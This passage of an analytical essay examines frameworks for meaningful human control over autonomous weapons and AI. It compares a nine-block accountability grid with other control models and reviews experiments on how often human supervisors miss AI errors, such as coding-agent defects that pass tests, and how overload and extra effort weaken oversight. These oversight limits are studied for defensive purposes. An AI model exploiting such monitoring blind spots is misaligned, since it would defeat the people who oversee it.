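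Verdiesen and colleagues assume no contact with the drone in flight, because communications might fail, an enemy might jam them or the operator might be unprepared. They acknowledge that nobody can then observe a violation as it happens or intervene. The assumption is realistic, but the example therefore cannot test whether the Glass Box fills the gaps it was meant to fill. They say the norms could cover behaviour in flight where contact is possible, and leave this to future work.

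They also write that such a process can "guarantee human oversight". At most, it can guarantee that a violation appears in the report, if people carry out every step and the flight record is accurate.

A series of clean reports also gives limited reassurance. If a drone violates a norm on a fraction r of its flights, independently each time, the chance of 100 flights without a violation is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. This stays above 5% until r reaches about 3%, so a drone that violates the norm about once every 40 flights could plausibly complete 100 without a violation. The estimate also assumes that future flights will resemble past ones, but the tracking condition depends on what the drone would do if they differed. Aler Tubella and colleagues allow observers to use simulation and formal verification as well as monitoring. These could cover situations the drone has not encountered, such as a jammer that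 moves, but the drone example used neither to examine the drone's own behaviour.

### Asking experts about values

Verdiesen also studied which values the norms should serve. She used an existing procedure called value deliberation, in which participants rank several options, discuss the values behind them and then rank the options again. The procedure aims for mutual understanding rather than agreement.

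A pilot with eight researchers produced no usable results because the two questionnaires could not be linked. For the main study, Verdiesen invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons, and 14 took part in two online sessions. Two filled in a questionnaire at the wrong time, leaving 12 usable results. The participants included soldiers, researchers, policymakers and people from industry and a non-governmental organisation. Half had worked with AI, and about a third had been in a war or conflict zone.

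In the scenario, the armed road-clearing drone detects movement behind a rock. In every option except the last, it then recognises either weapons aimed at the soldiers or the faces of the people holding them.

| Option | What the drone does | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recognises weapons and only warns the soldiers | 1 | 1 |
| B | Recognises weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
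| E | Identifies three opponents by their faces with 99% confidence and asks permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| C | Recognises weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| D | Identifies three opponents by their faces with 99% confidence and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
| F | None of the options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Between the rankings, participants chose relevant values from a list of 16 and discussed them. In the group's order, only C and D, the third- and second-least acceptable options, swapped places. Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options.

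The evidence for this is weak. The study had no group that ranked the options twice without a discussion, so the swap might have happened anyway. Verdiesen excluded the participant who came closest to serving as a control, because that person had finished the questionnaire before the discussion.

One participant could have caused the swap. The group ranking used a Borda count, which adds up the places that participants give each option, so the option with the lowest total is the most acceptable. Suppose, using invented totals, that C had 50 points and D had 51. If one participant who had put C fourth and D fifth reversed them, C would rise to 51 and D would fall to 50. With 12 participants, a small difference is quite possible.

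Most participants said afterwards that they had not changed their order, or had not meant to. Verdiesen suggests that some changed it unconsciously. But a few said they had changed it deliberately, and those changes could be enough to explain the result.

The part of the ranking that stayed the same is more informative. Both times, the group ranked every option in which a human decides whether to attack above both options in which the drone decides. However, this result reflects the views of only 12 selected people on one scenario. The group ranked option F ("none of the options") last, but this adds little, because anyone who finds a warning acceptable has a reason to rank F last, whatever they think of automatic attacks.

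In the discussion, military participants also disagreed with an expert in computer vision about the 99% confidence figure in options D and E. They thought it made the drone more reliable, while the expert thought it was too uncertain and made the system harder to understand. Neither view settles whether the figure applies to each person or to the group, the same ambiguity that led to the attack in Verdiesen's case of the three people behind a rock. Anyone turning "reliability" into a requirement would have to resolve this ambiguity first.

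The values participants considered most relevant were safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. They also complained that the list omitted values including distinction, necessity and precaution. These are basic principles of the law of war, so omitting them is a weakness in a study of weapons.

Verdiesen then asked four experts who had not taken part to comment on the results. The two who replied both said they could use the results in their work. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the results are correct or that another panel would reproduce them.

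### The missing link between values and norms

The study of values was never connected to the drone model. In 2021, Verdiesen and colleagues wrote that they were setting up an expert panel to provide values for the model. The panel took place, but nobody turned its results into norms. In her thesis, Verdiesen says she is convinced that this is possible in theory and in practice, and that further research is needed on how far it can go.

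Some of the values would be much easier to turn into checkable requirements than others. Predictability could become a requirement that an unarmed drone stay within 200 metres of its planned path, which an evaluator can check on a map. Proportionality is harder to check because it requires a commander to compare the civilian harm expected from an attack with the military advantage anticipated, and neither estimate appears in the drone's flight path. An evaluator could check that the commander wrote down both estimates before the attack. But if writing them down counts as proportionality, a commander could meet the requirement with poor estimates.

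The three norms in the drone example avoid this difficulty because they all concern where the drone flies. The example shows that the method can handle boundaries on a map, which armed forces already knew how to check. Verdiesen and colleagues call the example a toy and name privacy and other "fuzzier" norms as a direction for future work.

### How much testing has there been?

Verdiesen also held three interviews for background. She asked a professor at her university about the framework's academic relevance. To learn how current drone missions work, she spoke to a researcher at NLR, a Dutch aerospace institute, who had previously worked for the air force, and to two operators from the air force's drone squadron. Their answers helped her build the model of planning and debriefing and made it more realistic, but they did not test it.

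Verdiesen proposed two ways to evaluate the Petri net itself but carried out neither. The first is to compute every state the net can reach and look for faults, such as a way for a mission to fly without approval. This would be manageable for the debriefing, where three criteria and one comparison of flight paths, each with two possible results, give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. She notes that the software she suggests requires experience with particular programming tools. The second is to ask experts in military drones whether the modelled steps match real missions, preferably in a study led by an independent researcher.

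Searching the net's states could show that every recorded violation reaches the report, but not whether drone squadrons work that way. Experts could confirm that they do, but might miss a fault in the net. Neither evaluation would show whether the process leads to fewer violations or better explanations.

There has been no validation study of the framework as a whole, which Verdiesen attributes to a lack of time, and none of the simulation either. Her only case was tactical, and she notes that an operational or strategic setting might reveal other oversight problems. The framework has appeared in peer-reviewed journals, but reviewers of a conceptual paper judge its argument and do not test the framework on real missions.

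Nobody seems to have published a validation study since the thesis appeared in 2024. Researchers could do one without involving weapons. They could take past accidents with known causes, remove the official findings from the files and give the rest to two groups of investigators, only one of which uses the framework. If the group using the framework found no more of the causes than the other, the nine blocks would be a neat way to describe oversight but would not help much in improving it.

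## Do other models of control and safety already include governance?

Nobody has tested the nine blocks yet, so the best way to judge them is to compare them with the alternatives. Verdiesen considers three accounts of meaningful human control that appeared while she was working on her thesis. She places all three in the socio-technical layer, because they concern the interaction between people and machines, and concludes that they omit the governance layer.

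To say that these accounts disregard governance is a strong claim, because a theory can rely on institutions without describing them, which is a different fault from ignoring them. To tell whether the accounts have either fault, we need to know who decides what the machine may do, who gives people authority over it, and who can hold those people accountable for the result.

### Rules for each weapon and each use

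Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, assign three functions to human control. People must stop a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage. They must have enough control for a court to hold somebody criminally responsible for an unlawful attack. Finally, moral agents must make the decisions that affect people's lives, which excludes machines.

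How much control this takes depends on the weapon. A system that shoots down incoming shells cannot wait for an operator to approve every shot, whereas a weapon that hunts for vehicles in a town needs much closer control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, adapted a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who does what | When their rules would allow it |
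|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack. | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them. | By default |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack. | By agreed exception, for targets that people chose during planning, or in places such as the high seas where there are no civilians |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can abort. | By agreed exception, for purely defensive weapons that attack objects |
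| L5 | A program selects and attacks targets under goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement. | Almost never, unless the limits on time and space are so tight that the targeting decisions are really the operator's |

If-then rules match a weapon to a level of control. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part states the level. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured environment, humans must supervise it at L4. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning or swarming, count in favour of L1 or L2.

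The Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon, can loiter for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars. Nobody picks its targets in advance, and the enemy could move a mobile radar next to a school while the weapon is in the air. None of the suggested exceptions applies, so a human would have to choose each target.

The default would also settle the question about the armed road-clearing drone that Verdiesen put to her expert panel. It would allow only the option in which the drone warns the soldiers. The options in which it asks permission to attack are at L3, and those in which it attacks automatically are at L5.

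Amoroso and Tamburrini leave the exceptions to states, which would have to agree on each one. They sketch a treaty under which a government wanting an exception would notify the other parties, write the exception as an if-then rule and justify it. The treaty would also contain duties on training and design, and procedures for verification. All of these provisions belong in the governance layer before use, so Verdiesen's claim is wrong about this account. They are also more specific than the Dutch mission mandate in block 1.

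The proposed treaty's strict default would also mean that a veto leaves humans choosing the targets, whereas a veto in Geneva leaves everyone without a binding rule. But states would first have to conclude the treaty, which looks unlikely after the talks in November.

Amoroso and Tamburrini consider national weapons reviews a weaker substitute, because a government can change or override its own policy. A weapon that fails one review might then pass a later one.

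Institutions can affect a weapon's design. An early version of the British Brimstone missile searched for its own targets inside an area the operator had marked out. This did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a human select the target with a laser.

The proposal is weaker on what happens after the treaty is signed. Somebody would have to decide whether a stretch of desert is "sufficiently structured", and the state that wants to use the weapon there is a poor judge. Amoroso and Tamburrini ask for verification but do not say who would carry it out. No institution monitors the attack itself, so block 2 stays empty, and the main forum afterwards is a criminal court.

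Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules are nevertheless stricter than the nine-block framework on the weapons it was designed for. An autonomous weapon in the Dutch sense, which nobody can stop once its attack has begun, is at L5. The nine-block framework is meant for finding ways to oversee such a weapon, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini would rule out almost every use of it. They criticise the Dutch government's reliance on planning because a state owes civilians a continuing duty of care, which it cannot reliably fulfil if it gives up control at launch.

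### An army as the controller

*Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) combines two existing accounts. Merel Ekelhof's description of how armed forces plan and carry out attacks becomes the operational level, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, with its tracking and tracing conditions, becomes the design level.

The discussion of the operational level begins with an ordinary air strike on a military compound, at night and in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage, recommended weapons, aim points and a weather forecast. The flight then follows six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. But the pilot cannot see the compound, other people have already checked that it is a lawful target, and a computer suggests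 when to release the satellite-guided bombs.

Umbrello concludes that the pilot has little meaningful control, and that the relevant controller is the military as a whole, which he calls a "supraindividual agent". On this view, replacing the pilot with an autonomous aircraft reduces meaningful control less than it appears to.

At the design level, engineers make the weapon responsive to the reasons of commanders and other relevant people. The two levels depend on each other because planners supply the norms and objectives for the design, and the design determines which missions planners can sensibly give the weapon. Umbrello wants planners on the design teams, and thinks that "full" autonomy is unproblematic if both levels work properly. He is less confident about ground weapons, which are more likely to meet situations that the planners did not foresee.

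Verdiesen's objection is hard to reconcile with her own grid. In the Dutch version of the nine blocks, the targeting process occupies block 2, in the governance layer. Umbrello's operational level describes the same kind of process, and his design level extends control to policymakers, organisations and states. If targeting counts as governance in her grid, it should also count as governance in his account.

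She could reply that an autonomous weapon needs a monitor from outside the military, as her version of block 2 for such weapons requires. That is a fair criticism of Umbrello. When a weapon kills civilians, he traces the deaths to the briefing if their number is within the estimate that the planners accepted. If the number is disproportionate and exceeds that estimate, he treats it as a technical failure and asks whether the designers made the weapon responsive enough. But the military produced the estimate, and no outside body checks whether it was reasonable.

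Treating the army as one agent can also hide a failure of tracing, because the army may have all the relevant knowledge even if no single person in it does.

### Four properties and a hiring tool

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translate the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that engineers can work with:

1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain, and the AI stays within its boundaries.
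2. The humans and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the system, its context and each other.
3. The relevant humans and AI have enough ability and authority to control the system for the humans to act on their responsibility.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

In automated driving, an operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a vehicle's automation is supposed to work, such as certain roads and weather. The moral version adds what the system ought to do. For example, a hammer can injure somebody, but people ought to use it only on nails.

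One of their two illustrations is an AI hiring tool. Candidates record answers to set questions, and the software scores them on their facial expressions, words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software produces a shortlist without explaining the scores.

It is unclear who should set this tool's moral domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues assign this task to designers and developers, who would study the relevant reasons through literature, interviews and workshops. The employer may want less discrimination and more applicants, while candidates may want control over how they present themselves. The paper recommends an inclusive process but provides no way to resolve disagreements that remain after a workshop. In practice, the supplier or the employer would probably decide, unless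 a regulator stepped in. Participants in the process may also conclude that AI is unacceptable in a particular context, but an employer who bought the tool to save money has little reason to do so.

The third property includes an ordering adapted from work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A manager who can reject the shortlist but sees only the scores has the authority to control the outcome but not the ability. The paper lists training, oversight procedures, administrative discretion and policy among the things that determine people's ability and authority, so it does recognise that institutions matter.

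However, different institutions may set the two sides of "authority ≥ responsibility". The employer decides how much authority the manager has, and a court may later decide how much responsibility the manager bears for discrimination. If the employer expects managers to sign whatever the software produces and the court holds them personally liable, the third property fails in a way that better software would not fix.

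The fourth property requires that people who make a decision with moral implications be aware of their responsibility for it, and that others be able to trace what the system causes back to the decisions behind it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want a log of every relevant decision about design, use and policy, though they acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. An investigator could use the log to find out who set the pass mark and why. But rejected candidates would benefit only if they had a right to see the log, or if somebody with access to it had to hear their complaint.

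Verdiesen's claim is closest to the truth for this paper. The four properties need institutions to settle disputes, grant authority and read the logs, but the paper describes no such institutions.

### A general method with regulators in it

More recent work on meaningful human control explicitly includes institutions. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* groups the people and organisations around an autonomous technology into three levels. The innermost level contains the technology, its user and sometimes a remote supervisor. The next contains designers, manufacturers, the people who train users, and the environment the technology operates in. The outermost contains government, regulators and society.

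Regulators pass rules inwards, and experience passes outwards as "distal feedback". For example, public pressure after an accident might lead a regulator to require a software update or better training. Verdiesen wants a similar connection from block 3 back to block 1. The 2025 method also includes designers and trainers, who are missing from the nine blocks.

The paper criticises the nine-block framework for concentrating on accountability for weapons, which limits its use elsewhere. It adds that later work has remedied some of the shortcomings that Verdiesen and her colleagues found in meaningful human control. That work does add the missing institutions, at least on paper. But a regulator shown in a diagram may have no power to inspect anything, and the paper deliberately avoids explaining how society exerts its pressure. The diagram also includes no duty for anyone to explain their actions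 to anyone else.

One of the paper's nine principles is redundancy, which the theory of meaningful human control previously lacked. It means that some controls should be able to take over when others fail, as a remote supervisor might when a user becomes incapable. The nine-block framework does not specify which blocks should back each other up. The evidence for the general method is a literature review, with advice from six experts on which related concepts to compare.

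### Older models from safety engineering

Safety engineers included governments in their models long before philosophers began to discuss meaningful human control. In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published *Risk management in a dynamic society*, which describes six levels: government, regulators and associations, the company, its management, its staff and the work. Decisions travel down these levels as laws, regulations, company policies and plans, while information travels up as observations, work reports, incident reports and reviews.

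Rasmussen's model also includes the pressures on each level, such as politics, competition and changes in technology. The pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes people towards the limits of safe work. Each step can look reasonable, especially if nothing went wrong after the previous one, so an accident can happen without an unusual mistake.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed a related model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in 2004. In STAMP, accidents happen when a system's controls fail to enforce the limits that keep it safe. A controller may be a person, a machine or an organisation. It needs a goal, a way to act, a model of what it controls, and feedback to keep that model up to date.

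Analysts using a hazard analysis method based on STAMP consider four ways each control action could lead to harm: the controller fails to take it, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, an order for the road-clearing drone to return to base is useless if the operator gives it after the drone has crossed the restricted zone, so the analysts would next ask how the operator learns that the jammer has moved.

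Both models have helped explain real accidents, including one in the Canadian town of Walkerton in May 2000. Heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a well, and the contaminated water killed seven people and made more than 2,000 ill. Kim Vicente and Klaus Christoffersen analysed the outbreak with Rasmussen's model, and Leveson's group used STAMP.

The town's water operators had used too little chlorine for years and recorded false readings. The province had cut its environment ministry's budget and stopped testing water for towns, but had not required private laboratories to report dangerous results to health officials. When a laboratory found the contamination, it informed the utility's manager, who concealed the result.

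The nine blocks would cover some of this. The false readings are a fault in the records used for an account in block 6, and the missing duty to report could appear in block 1 if the analyst thought to look for it. But the grid has no place for the laboratory or the budget cuts, and no line from the laboratory to the health officials. An analyst using STAMP would look for that line, because the health officials could not warn people about water they believed to be safe.

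Commercial pressure is also missing from the nine blocks, perhaps because they were designed with armed forces in mind. An employer could fill every block for its hiring tool and still give managers so many applications that they have no time to question the tool's scores.

Investigators have applied the two safety models to many other accidents, in industries including aviation, rail and chemicals. This is a much better record than the nine blocks have, but the investigators already knew that an accident had happened, and a flexible model can fit almost any cause they find. The record shows that the models help people organise the causes of accidents, which is easier than preventing accidents.

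### What do the nine blocks add?

The main addition is a forum to which someone must explain and justify their conduct. In STAMP, information travels upwards so that controllers can correct what happens below, but the controllers do not have to justify their own conduct. Leveson warns that looking for someone to blame hinders learning from an accident. Walkerton was examined in both ways. The analyses explained why the controls failed, while a public inquiry questioned officials and politicians, and a criminal court sentenced the utility's manager and foreman.

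A community that has lost seven people reasonably wants both, but the two can conflict. People who expect punishment have a reason to hide their mistakes, so aviation authorities offer some protection from penalties to those who report them. A harsh forum in block 3 could therefore make the records it needs from block 9 less reliable.

The three phases are a smaller addition. STAMP already distinguishes a system's development from its operation, and accident investigation comes afterwards. The grid's advantage is that it requires an entry for every layer in every phase, so gaps are easy to see. Neither safety model would have made the lack of an independent monitor during an attack as obvious.

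### Oversight as a system of its own

Gaube and colleagues draw partly on Rasmussen in treating oversight as one safeguard within a larger system. They divide that system into a task layer, where people and AI do the work, and an oversight layer, where people oversee that work. Each layer has its own tasks, people and organisation, and the oversight layer may also have its own technology.

In the head scan example, the task layer contains the tool that looks for haemorrhages, the radiologist who uses it and the clinical protocols. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for a decline in the tool's performance, and the software that records diagnoses for them. One person can work in both layers, as when a radiologist uses the tool and also corrects its reports.

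This division shows that the technical row of the nine blocks covers the machine that does the work but omits the monitoring software, which is also a machine. If the software's data arrive a week late, even a skilled and conscientious safety officer may see the problem too late.

Gaube and colleagues further divide the oversight layer into three types. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns and may lead developers to retrain the AI, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In their example, a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports. This is close to the institutional process during use that Verdiesen's literature review did not find for block 2, but it is not independent because the officer works for the hospital.

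People at every level of oversight follow the same loop of monitoring the work, assessing the risk, deciding what to do, and intervening if necessary. Monitoring is a signal detection problem, in which the overseer has to pick out signs of a bad output from among many good ones. The signs must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that would work in the circumstances.

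Overseers face a signal-detection trade-off, because if they demand stronger evidence before intervening, they create fewer errors but miss more of the tool's. In an invented example, the tool gets 20 of 1,000 scans wrong. An overseer who catches 80% of these errors corrects 16, but if the same overseer also overturns 5% of the 980 correct outputs, that creates 49 new errors. The total rises from 20 errors to 53, which may still be worthwhile if a missed haemorrhage is much worse than a false alarm. It is therefore not enough for block 5 to contain someone who understands the system and can interact with it.

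Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This finding is useful and specific, but the trials were meant to test whether the template was feasible and useful in practice. They did not show that it reduces harm, which is Gaube and colleagues' criterion for effective oversight.

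Organisations using the template record the reasons for decisions so that auditors can examine them. The template does not require an outside forum that can impose consequences, and it covers the wider legal system only as background.

| Model | Who sets the limits | Which institution acts during use | Who can demand an account | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | States, through a treaty with agreed exceptions | None; individual operators choose, approve or abort attacks | Criminal courts | Legal and ethical argument, with existing weapons as examples |
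| Umbrello | Military planners and designers, under the laws of war | The military itself | Nobody named outside the military | Conceptual argument and one air strike as an example |
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Designers and developers, after consulting other people | The organisation that uses the system | Nobody named | Two illustrative scenarios |
| *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* | Government, regulators and designers | A regulatory authority | Nobody named | Literature review and expert advice |
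| Rasmussen's hierarchy | Each level, for the level below | Regulators and company management | No separate forum | Many accident analyses |
| STAMP | Each controller, for what it controls | Regulators and company management | No separate forum | Many accident analyses |
| Gaube and colleagues | Lawmakers and the organisation that uses the system | Compliance officers | Auditors can examine records, but no forum with sanctions is required | Template tried in four fields |
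| Nine-block framework | Institutions that issue mandates and set up forums | None found for autonomous weapons | Forums that can impose sanctions | One case and no validation study |

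## Can anyone oversee a system while it is running?

The nine-block framework is weakest in its middle column, where autonomous weapons have neither an independent monitor (block 2) nor ongoing control (block 5). Filling those blocks makes sense only if people can do both jobs. Many experiments have now tested how well operators can do them, and most of the results are discouraging. The most useful evidence on institutions comes from air traffic control and stock exchanges, where outsiders have supervised other organisations' operations in real time for decades.

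### People checking a machine's work

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when it fails. Recent experiments with AI suggest that supervisors often don't notice when the AI fails.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. The researchers controlled whether the agent's code was correct, and in two tasks it was. In another two, the code failed a set of automatic checks, and a comment explained the fault. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

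The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking supervisors whether all is well is therefore a poor way to check block 5. Heart and breathing data from a smartwatch were no better. Time spent on the task was more informative. People averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

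The catch rate at work may well be lower, because four of the six tasks contained some kind of fault, and someone whose system fails once a month has much less reason to look closely. A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

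Supervisors also object less when objecting is more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Half the participants only had to mark the wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them. The second group missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

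As with the head scans, similar accuracy is not very reassuring where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. People will probably use an abort button less if they have to fill in a form when they press it.

The participants also caught 82% of the errors that made a figure look wrong, such as an incorrect digit, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the definitions they had been given.

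Even warning people about a specific fault in a system may not stop them from following its advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these people followed its advice as often as those with the fair AI followed theirs.

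The professionals' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, so they had a reason to follow any advice that seemed accurate. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. This suggests that part of the fault lay in block 1, because nobody had decided whether the company's interests or fairness should come first.

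Some evidence is encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to review default judgments, which courts issue when one side fails to respond. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and its good recommendations improved their accuracy more than its bad ones reduced it. The result was weaker in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which tested questions where the AI had low confidence. People were only slightly able to tell good suggestions from bad, adopting 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the incorrect ones.

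*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. Mistakes in these tasks, such as misreading an emissions table, harm no one. Higher stakes might make supervisors more careful, but real supervision also involves long, dull shifts in which almost nothing goes wrong. One exception is *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), which followed people and AI agents through three real experiments. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. Other agents also caught many errors, so a low human share does not necessarily mean that the rest went undetected.

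### What makes supervisors better

Skill in the underlying work seems to matter more than familiarity with the machine. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Training for block 4 should cover the work itself as well as the controls. Gaube and colleagues point out that people who rely on AI may lose that skill through lack of practice, so an organisation has to pay to maintain it.

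Feedback may also help. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results. Practice alone could explain the rise, since all participants received feedback. Airports already use a similar method. Their screening machines insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, so staff regularly have something to find and learn at once whether they missed it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong. It adds that overriding the machine should not harm anyone's career, which can easily happen where managers count cases per hour.

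Better alerts are a cheaper option, but the evidence for them is weaker. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor simulated cars and drones. Up to three other vehicles approached from about 50 metres away at 15 metres a second, leaving a little over three seconds to respond. A vest that vibrated on the side of the danger raised people's ratings of their own awareness without adding to their workload. But these were self-ratings, and the programmers who missed silent defects also thought they had done well.

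### How many systems can one person supervise?

Even a skilled supervisor can be overloaded. According to *GURU* (2026), US civil rules let one person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. In field studies, by contrast, one person supervised 100 robots of different types, but the supervisor's workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

In a hypothetical case, one person supervises 20 systems, each of which asks for help three times an hour, and each request takes 90 seconds. The requests need 20 × 3 × 1.5 = 90 minutes of attention every hour, so the supervisor could not handle them all, however skilled or motivated. With 10 systems, the load is 45 minutes an hour, which looks comfortable.

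Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out, which *FleetScape* (2026) describes as an estimate of how many drones one person can control. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a machine can work between interactions divided by the length of an interaction. Here that is 20 minutes divided by 1.5 minutes, or about 13 systems.

But 13 is too many, because requests don't arrive in an orderly line. If they arrive at random, and s is the length of a request and ρ the share of the hour the supervisor is busy, the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is:

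W = ρs / 2(1 − ρ)

| Systems | Attention needed per hour | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.5 minutes | 27 seconds |
| 10 | 45 minutes | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 13 | 58.5 minutes | About 29 minutes |
| 20 | 90 minutes | Keeps growing, with 20 more unanswered requests every hour |

Whether 10 systems are manageable therefore depends on what they do during the two and a quarter minutes they wait. A delivery robot can stand still, but a drone drifting towards a restricted zone cannot. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment with alert, rested remote operators of automated vehicles, similarly concluded that people can handle several requests at once within limits that depend largely on how long a vehicle can go without attention.

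The averages don't show the worst case. If a radio mast fails and all 10 systems request help at once, the last one waits 13.5 minutes. The calculation also leaves out silent faults, which systems don't report. A supervisor with 10 systems has 15 minutes an hour left to look for them, or 90 seconds per system. The programmers who dealt with silent faults needed nearly 11 minutes, though their task was very different.

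A manager also cannot work out how many reviewers a system needs from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

A second supervisor would bring the load for 20 systems down to 45 minutes each, but adding supervisors doesn't help when a machine acts faster than anyone can react. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that such a machine may have to work more slowly, or decide fewer things by itself, until people can keep up. Business competition and war will create strong pressure to make machines faster and more autonomous instead.

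### Air traffic control

Air traffic control comes close to a working example of block 2. Controllers do not work for the airlines whose aircraft they direct. They watch the aircraft live and keep them apart, typically by at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically on main routes. Pilots must follow their instructions except in an emergency.

Air traffic controllers can oversee aircraft in flight for three reasons. Radar and transponders give them the same data about every aircraft, whichever airline owns it. The law gives them authority over pilots. And although an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, it carries spare fuel so that it can circle, divert or land. On 11 September 2001, US authorities ordered every civil aircraft to land, and about 4,500 did so safely.

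Controllers also benefit from having a narrow job. They mainly need to know whether two aircraft will come too close, which depends on positions and speeds. They do not supervise what happens inside the aircraft. In October 2018, software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX relied on a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down, and 189 people died. The crew had told controllers about a flight control problem, but the controllers could not see what the software was doing or switch it off.

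An outside supervisor can also make things worse. In July 2002 a controller in Zurich, working two stations alone, noticed late that two aircraft were about to collide over the German town of Überlingen. He told one crew to descend just as their onboard collision warning system told them to climb. They obeyed him. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own system had instructed, and the two collided, killing 71 people. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the onboard system. Anyone who adds a monitor in block 2 has to decide beforehand which one prevails when the monitor, the operator and the machine disagree.

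### Trading halts

Stock exchanges supervise differently. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, US exchanges normally stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes. They do so again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. Trading was halted under these rules four times in March 2020, each time at the 7% limit.

Financial exchanges operate under conditions similar to those in aviation. An exchange can monitor every order it receives, its members have agreed to its rules, and closing the market is fairly safe, though expensive for anyone who urgently needs to sell. But nobody at the exchange has to judge whether a particular fall in prices is reasonable, because people chose the thresholds for halting trading in advance and a computer applies them. The computer can act within seconds. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic five-second pause in trading of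 a heavily traded futures contract was enough for its price to stabilise.

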